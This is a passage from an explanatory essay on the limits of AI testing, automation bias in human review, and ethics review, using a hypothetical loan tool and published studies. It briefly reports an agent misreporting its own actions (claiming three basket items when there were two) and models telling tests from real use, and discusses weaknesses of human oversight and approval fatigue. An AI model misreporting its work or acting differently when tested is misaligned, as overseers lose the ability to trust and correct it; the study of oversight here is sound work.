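Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who reported operations without complications, for use with more than 30 cases. For the loan tool, after 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 1 in 1,000. A lender that makes 100,000 decisions a day could therefore have 100 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the testers would need 300,000 cases without a failure, as many as the lender decides in three days.

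The 1 in 1,000 is an upper limit, and the real rate may be much lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn against using the limit as an estimate. In their example, an X-ray dye caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a new dye caused none in its first 167 patients. The formula gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new dye, 12 times the known risk of the old one. When they combined the 167 patients with a judgement based on experience of the old dye, their estimate was 0.022%, with an upper limit of 0.11%. Using that experience is reasonable if the two dyes are chemically similar. A bank could likewise use its experience of one version of a tool when testing the next, but it has no such experience when it buys its first AI tool.

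A practical number of tests provides very little evidence about failures that are rare enough. A system that fails once in 100,000 cases has a 97% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row, and one that fails once in a million has a 99.7% chance. Passing them all barely helps to distinguish the two systems, though one fails ten times as often. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a general proof for tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers from a model. For any fixed limit on the number of trials, there is a harm rate below which finding no harm is not informative evidence of safety.

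Systems often fail some of their tests, and testers then want to know whether they have found all the ways the system can fail. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method in which testers draw cases at random and, after each one, update an upper bound on the chance that the next case will reveal a failure they haven't seen before. They stop when the bound falls below a limit they set in advance. The method controls the risk of stopping too early, even though testers look at the results as they go.

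All these calculations assume that the test cases have the same mix as the cases the system will handle in use. Even then, a bound on the failure rate for all applicants may not hold for each kind of applicant. If 1% of applicants are self-employed, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them, and even if the system handles all 30 correctly, its failure rate for that group could still be nearly 10%.

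### When use differs from the test

The bank's old loans are convenient test cases because the bank knows which were repaid, but it has no such outcomes for applicants it refused. If it refused most self-employed applicants in the past, it has few outcomes for them, and the tool will assess many people unlike anyone in the test.

The first version of Epic's sepsis tool, released in 2018, is the best-known case of a large gap between a developer's results and a customer's. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The tool missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Only 12% of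 alerts were for patients who had sepsis later in their stay, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case.

Results varied at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across published checks of the first version. The model did as well as Epic had reported at some hospitals and worse than chance in at least one.

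In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it over 227,091 visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare the health systems, the researchers set each one's alert threshold at the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

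| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and this time the results were close to Epic's own, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.86. But a threshold chosen at one site still didn't work well at another. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

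The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count result, because the tool is unreliable that early without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using the second version, and more than 100 were still using the first.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that results from tests before release don't reliably predict how AI systems perform in real use. One cause is that developers may have trained a model on the questions that testers later use, so a good score partly reflects memory. Another is that the tests leave out conditions that matter. When researchers adjusted language models to sound warm, the models became 10 to 30 percentage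 points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly changed. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

That report covers research published before December 2025, but newer models still have a similar gap. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants.

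Part of that fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right on 97% of independent tries gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. The scores also don't show how often these models fail on everyday requests, because the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The difference between the two scores still matters to anyone who uses a model for routine work. Customers repeat themselves and phrase the same facts in different ways, so a test that includes each question only once can't show whether they will get the same answer each time.

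### When the requirement is wrong

A system can meet its requirement on realistic test cases and still do the wrong thing. The loan tool, for example, passes an accuracy test even though it uses postcodes.

This also contributed to the poor results of Epic's first sepsis tool. Its developers identified sepsis partly from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from the moment a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that the tool had learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. It also used antibiotics as an input. Epic had measured something of little use to a doctor who hadn't yet suspected sepsis, though Singh did not accuse the company of miscalculating. The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 reflects a different definition of sepsis as well as different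 patients, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

Dutta and colleagues measured the effect of the definition alone by judging one set of scores from the second version against three official definitions of sepsis.

| Definition and its main use | Cases of sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, for research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1, for reports on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
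| Adult Sepsis Event, for public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A hospital that required an AUC of at least 0.9 would accept the tool under SEP-1 and reject it under the other two definitions. But on a measure that gives more weight to avoiding false alarms than AUC does, the tool did best under Sepsis-3.

They also looked only at scores from before doctors had ordered a lactate test. Ordering this blood test is often an early sign that doctors suspect sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants a warning before its doctors have noticed anything.

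Tests of language models have the same difficulty, because somebody has to define a harmful answer. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts the number of failures in use by multiplying the expected number of requests by the failure rate in tests. It makes this forecast under three definitions of failure. The strictest counts only harmful answers, the next adds every answer in which the model didn't refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. A company that plans its staffing around the strictest definition may be unprepared for the complaints predicted under the broadest.

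### When the test leaves out the users

Testers usually examine the software alone, although what happens to a patient or a borrower depends on what people do with its output. In the 2021 Michigan study, the tool flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (33%), but doctors had already given most of them timely antibiotics. Only 183 of those flagged, or 7% of all patients with sepsis, had not received timely treatment. The alerts could therefore have led to earlier treatment for at most 7% of patients with sepsis, and only if doctors noticed those 183 alerts among several thousand false ones.

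The same thing could happen at the bank if the tool and the officers find the same applications difficult.

There is less direct evidence on this than on the other two problems. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which a model's accuracy when working alone did not reliably predict how well people performed with its help. In another, experienced programmers believed AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down by 19% on complex tasks. The AI tools in that study are now more than a year old, and current ones may well save time. The programmers' mistaken belief is still a reason to measure the work itself instead of asking users whether the tool helps.

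Measuring a tool while people are using it can distort the results. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if doctors order cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order them, so a false alarm can be counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, but they found no change in sepsis rates after the new version came into use, so the effect was probably small.

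### How far better testing can go

Some of these problems come from poor tests, and running more and better ones is a good answer to them. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, argues that the gap must be closed promptly.

Running ten times as many tests without a failure makes the statistical upper bound on the failure rate ten times lower. This can take little human effort when software can generate and mark the test cases. The extra cases need to be varied, though, because similar tests tend to miss the same faults.

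More effort also makes a test more like real use. A silent trial like the one at Mass General Brigham uses the hospital's own patients, equipment and habits, and costs far less than a failed launch. *Humanity's First Exam* is itself a better test, since it revealed inconsistency that single tries had missed. After release, the bank can turn unusual cases from its log into new tests. But no test before release can include events that haven't happened yet. Dutta and colleagues checked performance weekly for nearly six months and found no decline. The loan tool would also have passed a six-month trial, because interest rates didn't rise until the eighth month.

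Running more test cases doesn't correct a wrong requirement. If the bank runs 300,000 applications against a requirement that leaves out ethnic origin, it will only be more confident in a verdict that leaves it out too. Testers can help by reporting results under several definitions, as Dutta and colleagues did, so that managers see how much the results depend on the choice. Somebody still has to decide which definition fits the purpose and whether the purpose is acceptable, because test results can't settle either question.

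The bank can include the users by running a trial in which officers decide old applications with the tool's help. The officers' time makes this expensive. At five minutes each, 3,000 applications take 250 hours, while the software alone might score them in minutes. If the bank can afford to test only 300 and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be 1 in 100. The officers also know they are in a trial, and may check the tool more carefully than they will after a year of seeing it get most applications right.

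## Human review and automation bias

The loan tool's score for the misleading file would pass any test against the tool's own rules. The loan officer can tell the score is wrong because she knows about the lost job from the employer's letter, and the tool never processed that fact.

People who judge others for a living meet such facts all the time. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026) invited Greek teachers to comment at the end of an experiment on AI grading. One teacher asked whether AI could recognise that a student had missed lessons through illness, or had learned little because the teachers were away. Another asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if the school held the child back. Of the comments that expressed reservations, about three quarters were about moral questions or individual circumstances, and only a quarter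 were about technical limits.

A reviewer can also notice a combination of values that nobody thought to test. If a form gives the applicant's age as 23 and his time with his employer as 30 years, an officer who reads both lines will know something is wrong, even if she has never seen that mistake before. But she may not read both lines if the score looks plausible.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output and to discount evidence against it. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, an officer might overlook the employer's letter because the tool raised no warning. A commission error happens when a person follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite contrary information. The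 officer makes this error if the tool recommends refusing a weekly-paid applicant and she agrees, even though the payslips in front of her show enough income.

Skitka's first study, published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Half the students had only the instruments, while the other half also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but that the instruments never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong advice about six more. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the study as a warning about cockpit design.

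On average, students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed its wrong advice an average of 3.9 times out of six, and only one student never followed it.

Yet the students with the aid handled more events correctly overall, 88.7 out of 100 against 83.7. The aid was right about 88 events, and its help with those outweighed the damage on the other 12. The aid is therefore worth installing if the only goal is good average performance. But an organisation that relies on human review needs the person to catch the aid's mistakes, and the students became much worse at that.

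Rare errors make vigilance even harder. If 2% of the loan tool's recommendations are wrong and the officer reviews 40 files a day, she sees fewer than one wrong recommendation a day on average, and she may never learn which ones were wrong. After a few weeks of finding no errors, she may conclude that checking is a waste of time, and for any single file she would nearly always be right. Lisanne Bainbridge described a related "irony of automation" in 1983. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises it this way: the more a system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness decline, so the operator is least prepared when she has to step in.

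In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. A second person may not help much either. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events (omission errors) and to follow wrong advice (commission errors). In that study, training about automation bias did reduce commission errors, but not omission errors.

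Alberdi et al. (2009) object to calling this behaviour "over-reliance" because the term can lead managers to the wrong remedy. Several mechanisms produce the same errors, and more training addresses only some of those mechanisms. For example, an officer with 40 files may read the flagged ones first and run out of time for the rest, regardless of how much she trusts the tool.

### Experiments with doctors and teachers

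Students in a simulator have little experience and nothing at stake, so their results may not apply to professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

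| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The researchers invented the suggestions and made 12 of the 40 wrong, and few hospitals would keep a product with that error rate. The results therefore show how strongly radiologists defer to advice, but do not indicate how many patients a real product would harm.

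Training in AI doesn't remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to use recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the errors affected only the three cases in which they were planted, scores on those cases were about 23 percentage points lower.

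Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* describes an earlier and larger experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose the cause of hospital patients' acute breathing problems. A deliberately biased AI tool lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, even though the tool explained its answers.

These experiments don't show whether people defer to machines in particular or to anyone who has already given an answer. Goulas and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two. They showed each of 1,339 teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist stated which of the five answers were correct, so a teacher only had to count to find the fair mark. The 5 was too harsh for some teachers' exercises, which had four correct answers (a fair mark of 8), and too lenient for others, which had one (a fair mark of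 2). The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI system had.

When the original mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points away from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.59 points for teachers who thought it came from AI. That is a difference of 0.20 points, or 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22%. On either figure, most of the remaining error has nothing to do with AI. People who mark second tend to stay near the first mark, so the bank would have much the same problem if a junior colleague produced the scores.

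When the original mark was too lenient, the AI label made no detectable difference. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, explained in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people take strictness in a machine for competence. If loan officers think the same way, they will find the tool's wrong refusals harder to overrule than its wrong approvals. This would be unfortunate for a bank, because only wrong approvals eventually appear in its accounts.

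The label had its largest effect on teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the confidence intervals overlap.

A trial with real patients had more reassuring results. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with the notes of physicians who didn't. Software could barely distinguish the two sets, so the study found no sign that physicians had copied what the chatbot wrote. However, the comparison doesn't show what the physicians would have done if the chatbot had been wrong.

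### Deciding before seeing the answer

One popular remedy is to have reviewers make their own decision before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and some evidence supports it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that clinicians who saw the AI's recommendation first deferred to it more.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people oversee a failing AI better when they judge each case before seeing its answer. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. During the study, it was right in 90% of cases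 in the first block, then 60%, 50% and 0%. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before classifying each recording. The others classified it first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall, and in the last block only 52% of their final answers were right, against 65% in the group that saw the AI's answer first. Their initial answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, but after seeing the AI's answers they changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

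In the first block, participants would have done better by copying the AI, which was right 90% of the time. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, so Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants began to doubt themselves instead of the system.

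Each group had 24 people, so the reversal in the last block could be partly due to chance. The researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture in that block as an extra warning sign, so they can't separate the effects of the two changes. Real systems usually decline more gradually, which would presumably make the decline harder to notice. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect it because they can monitor many decisions at once.

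The bank could still get some value from the officer's first decision if it didn't ask her to revise it. She could record her decision before seeing the score, and the bank could send every disagreement with the score to a second officer. The experiment didn't test this arrangement, but in the later blocks the participants' first answers were the best information available, and that information was lost when they changed their minds.

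### Errors that people and models share

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often people and models fail on the same questions. They assembled 3,957 questions like those people face when supervising AI, such as whether a model is being deceptive or whether an agent's plan is unsafe. The study had 416 human participants. For each question, the researchers treated the most common answer among three people as a small committee's answer.

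Without help, the committees were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%, but often on different ones. On 12.7% of all questions, the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%.

The researchers then tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet gave up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's model Gemini divided the question into smaller tasks and filled in the answers for which its confidence was high. The table shows how often the committees were right. The figures in the last row are calculated from the others.

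| Questions | No help, compared with Sonnet | Help from Sonnet | No help, compared with Gemini | Help from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Those the model got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Those the model got right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |

Overall accuracy barely changed with either kind of help. But the committees became much less likely to be correct when the model was wrong, and more likely to be correct when the model was right. A manager who looked only at the first row would conclude that the help was harmless. Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so something other than the help may account for part of the change.

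Listing the right answer did little good. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% on questions about values. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so something else must have made the wrong ones more convincing, perhaps the explanations that came with them.

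Sonnet's suggestions increased the covariance in the earlier formula. Without them, the committee and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. With them, both were wrong on about 27.5%.

The loan tool can have the same effect on an officer. If she sees a score of 38 first, she reads the file looking for what might justify it. She looks harder at the debts than at the pay, and she may not read the letter at all because nothing in the score refers to it. An officer who starts with the file also makes mistakes, but they are less likely to be the same ones the tool makes.

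More effort doesn't necessarily restore a reviewer's independence from the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers from a version of GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. Afterwards, participants were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. In another experiment, participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they questioned it. This improved their accuracy where the model was wrong but gave them no overall advantage.

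### What a catch rate means for 1,000 loans

Suppose the loan tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 of them are wrong. An officer who catches 36.7% of the wrong ones stops about seven and lets 13 through, while one who catches 20.6% stops about four and lets 16 through. These rates are for illustration only. They come from Shi and colleagues' study of three-person committees answering difficult questions, and a single loan officer might do better or worse.

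The officer could also replace correct answers with wrong ones among the other 980 recommendations. Where Sonnet was right, unaided committees were wrong on about 24% of questions. At that rate, an officer who always replaced the tool's answer with her own would correct seven errors and introduce more than 230 new ones. At the error rate of the committees that saw Sonnet's suggestions, she would introduce about 160.

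A real officer would overrule the tool far less often than this. But the figures show why deference can be sensible. When a tool is right 98% of the time, a less accurate officer should usually follow it, but she needs some way to recognise the exceptions. Software can't yet do that reliably for her. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of confidence measures and rules for choosing between the person's answer and the model's. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination afterwards, the results averaged 0.3 points worse than always using whichever source was better overall.

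### Reviewing AI agents

A loan score is a single number, but an AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, and each step can go wrong. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person in charge of an agent has to pursue her own goal while granting permissions, checking the agent's choices, judging whether its actions are safe and trying to foresee their consequences. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than she can read them.

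Many agents pause and ask for approval before an important action. An employee who receives 50 such requests a day would need more than four hours to check them properly, at five minutes each. If she spends ten seconds on each, or about eight minutes in total, she is approving out of habit. Mitchell and colleagues use the established term "approval fatigue" for the point at which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

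Testing can't fully replace human review of AI agents, because agents are built to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions and nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people have to supervise agents while they run, even though current products make this very hard to do well.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. The employees could edit its plan, take over the browser and read a record of every step. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed the agent's record that it had added three items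 to a shopping basket, although the basket contained only two.

The researchers then designed a new display that shows what the task requires and what the agent has assumed. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster with the new display, but their final accuracy was not meaningfully better. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than users of the old display were. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. The groups were small, and the agent was an early one. A better agent would make fewer mistakes, which would give its reviewer even less reason to expect one.

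Mitchell and colleagues also warn that long use of AI weakens the skills that review depends on. People who hand over a task get less practice at looking for evidence, weighing alternatives and noticing what is unusual. New employees may never learn to do the work at all. An officer who joined the bank after it bought the loan tool, and who has never converted weekly pay to monthly pay herself, is unlikely to notice that the tool multiplies by 4. Theirs is a position paper that draws on early studies and users' own reports, so the size and speed of the loss remain uncertain. If the loss is real, organisations have another reason to have reviewers decide first. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that this might preserve diagnostic skill, although it didn't improve accuracy in their experiment.

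### Green's objection to oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that requiring a reviewer can do harm. He says people can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them, for reasons like those above. Yet the policies make it easier for a government to justify a flawed or controversial algorithm, because an official will supposedly correct its mistakes. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. The public therefore gets a false sense of security, and the people who chose the system escape responsibility for it.

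The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the same shift of blame a "moral crumple zone". As Dovetail explains, human operators take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an "illusion of human control" when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

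Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before it could use one. The public would be able to examine the justification and the evidence.

Whether his objection applies to a particular system depends on what the organisation would have done without a reviewer. If the bank would use the tool anyway, the officer who catches four of its 20 errors helps modestly, by reducing the number of failures to 16. But if the bank's board approved the tool only because an officer would check every decision, her presence allows the other 16 failures to happen. The board should then compare those 16 with the mistakes officers made when they assessed applications without the tool. Officers may have made more than 16, in which case the tool is still an improvement, but the board can't know this unless somebody has counted.

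Green's evidence and the experiments on automation bias are a good reason to reject a policy that merely requires a human to be present, but they don't show that review is worthless. Participants in the heart-sound experiment corrected many of the AI's errors, and the committees in Shi and colleagues' study were right on hundreds of questions the model got wrong.

### When review helps

Review is most useful when the reviewer has information that the model lacks. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a language model had done better than either people or the model alone. The participants probably owed part of their success to answering the questions they knew about and trusting the model on the rest. On factual questions, people who sent the model more than one message were less likely to be right. The participants' advantage over the model came from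 their own knowledge, and it will shrink as models become more accurate. The employer's letter gives the reviewer a different kind of advantage, because even a more accurate model can't use a document it doesn't receive.

Independent information can also come from other AI models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The researchers gave both cues together, so it isn't clear which one helped. The ratings also wouldn't help with an error that all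 the models share, and Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet's errors overlapped more with Gemini's than with people's.

An officer who spends five minutes on each of 1,000 applications works for about 83 hours. That is more than 11 hours for each error she stops at a catch rate of 36.7%, and about 20 hours at 20.6%. A manager who sees those figures will want to cut the time per file, which would probably lower the catch rate further. The bank might do better to give the officer 20 minutes for each file that contains a letter or an unusual work history, because those are the files where she is most likely to know more than the tool. No one would review the remaining files, so the bank would have to rely on testing for them.

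A reviewer who spots an error also needs to be able to act on it without fear. Gaube and colleagues require that she understand when to intervene and have enough control to do so. In medicine, the law may discourage her from intervening. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article, reports that researchers found doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A bank puts similar but weaker pressure on its officers if they must write a page to overrule the tool but can agree with it in one click.

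People improve at a task when they find out how they did. The loan officer learns slowly, because borrowers take months or years to default, and she never finds out whether the people she refused would have repaid. Even prompt feedback may not be enough. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) report in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. A general warning helps a little. In an experiment for *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned said afterwards that they had detected errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. But recognising that a system makes errors is easier than catching a particular one. Megalokonomou recommends showing people exactly how and when their judgement is likely to fail.

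Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes that organisations plant known errors among the cases, measure how many their reviewers catch and set thresholds at which the machine must defer to a person. The planted errors give reviewers feedback and make errors more common. If the bank plants 20 errors in every 1,000 files, the officer sees a wrong recommendation about once in 25 files instead of once in 50, and she can learn the same day whether she caught the planted ones.

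Planting errors also gives the bank a catch rate to compare with the cost of her time. If it plants 50 errors over a few months and she catches 18, her true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between a quarter and a half. The bank has to remove the planted files before they affect a customer, and it should vary them so that she can't learn to recognise the fakes. It can only plant the kinds of error it already knows about, so the bank can't infer from a high score whether she would have turned to the back of the file and read the letter.

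## Ethics review

A bank could fix every error its testers and loan officers find and still have a tool it shouldn't use. Ethics reviewers ask whether the bank should score people this way at all, using these facts about them.

Improving a system can make matters worse when its purpose is wrong. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, give the example of facial recognition that works equally well on every group. An authoritarian government can still use it to track down dissidents, and greater accuracy helps it find more of them. The harm in Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair also came from faults of purpose or law.

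### Who decides and who can refuse

People use the term "ethics review" for several procedures that give reviewers very different powers.

| Type of review | Who decides | When | Can the reviewers refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ethics committee | Usually the committee, at a university or hospital | Before researchers collect data | Usually, but some committees only advise |
| Company review board | Usually executives, after hearing the board | Before research or release, if the company asks | Depends on the company, and many boards only advise |
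| Algorithmic impact assessment | The organisation that wants to use the system | Before launch | No, though in Canada the score determines which safeguards the system needs |
| Outside peer review, as in Canada | The department, after reading the experts' report | Before launch | No |

Research ethics committees usually have the most power, but their remit is narrow. In the United States these committees, called institutional review boards, protect the people who take part in a study. Under federal rules, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying what the researchers learn. Bernstein and colleagues explain that many boards therefore decline to review AI research that doesn't directly involve human participants. A university team could develop the loan tool from old records without a board ever discussing the people whom banks will later refuse.

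A company can give its ethics board a wider remit. Since 2013, Microsoft Research has run an ethics review programme that also considers effects on communities and societies. But a company can also ignore or close its board, and outsiders seldom see what the board recommended.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to cover harms to society that its institutional review board leaves out. Bernstein and his co-authors, who designed it, tied it to funding so that busy researchers would take part. An AI institute at the university does not release a grant until the researchers have completed the review.

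The researchers submit a statement, usually one to several pages long, with their grant proposal. In the first part, they describe the project's main risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the second, they state principles that people in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their design applies these principles. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

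The institute first judges the proposals on scientific merit and sends only those it wants to fund for ethics review. At least two professors then read each one. One knows the general field, and the other brings a different perspective, for example from history or philosophy. Each gives written comments and a score from 1 to 5 for their level of concern. The researchers see only the comments. The chairs use the score to help choose which proposals the whole panel should discuss.

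After the discussion, the panel clears some proposals and asks the teams behind the others to respond. A chair handles the exchange, which may take several rounds. The panel then recommends whether to release the money, and the institute makes the final decision.

One large proposal was for AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers, and whose data the researchers would collect. It also pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled might concentrate on those least likely to drop out. In reply, the researchers committed to designing the tutors for use with a teacher in the room and to testing them with diverse groups of students. Somebody could later check whether the team made these design changes.

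The outcome was weaker for a project on sensing stress at work, a technology that oppressive employers could use to monitor their staff. The researchers first promised to take privacy seriously, then described how they would protect their data. The panel finally accepted a commitment to explain the importance of the privacy features in every paper from the project, but an employer who later buys the technology can ignore those papers.

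In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller ones. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the smaller ones, and eventually supported all 41. For 26 of the 35 smaller proposals, panel members raised risks that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

Researchers from 23 of the smaller projects answered a survey. All of them were willing to go through the process again, and 58% felt that it had influenced their project's design. But only four of the 16 people interviewed could name a concrete change. One of them had changed the guiding question of a project on buildings and well-being so that it began with privacy. Six others were too early in their projects to name changes but expected some. Another said the panel's comments might have changed the project if the team hadn't already collected its data.

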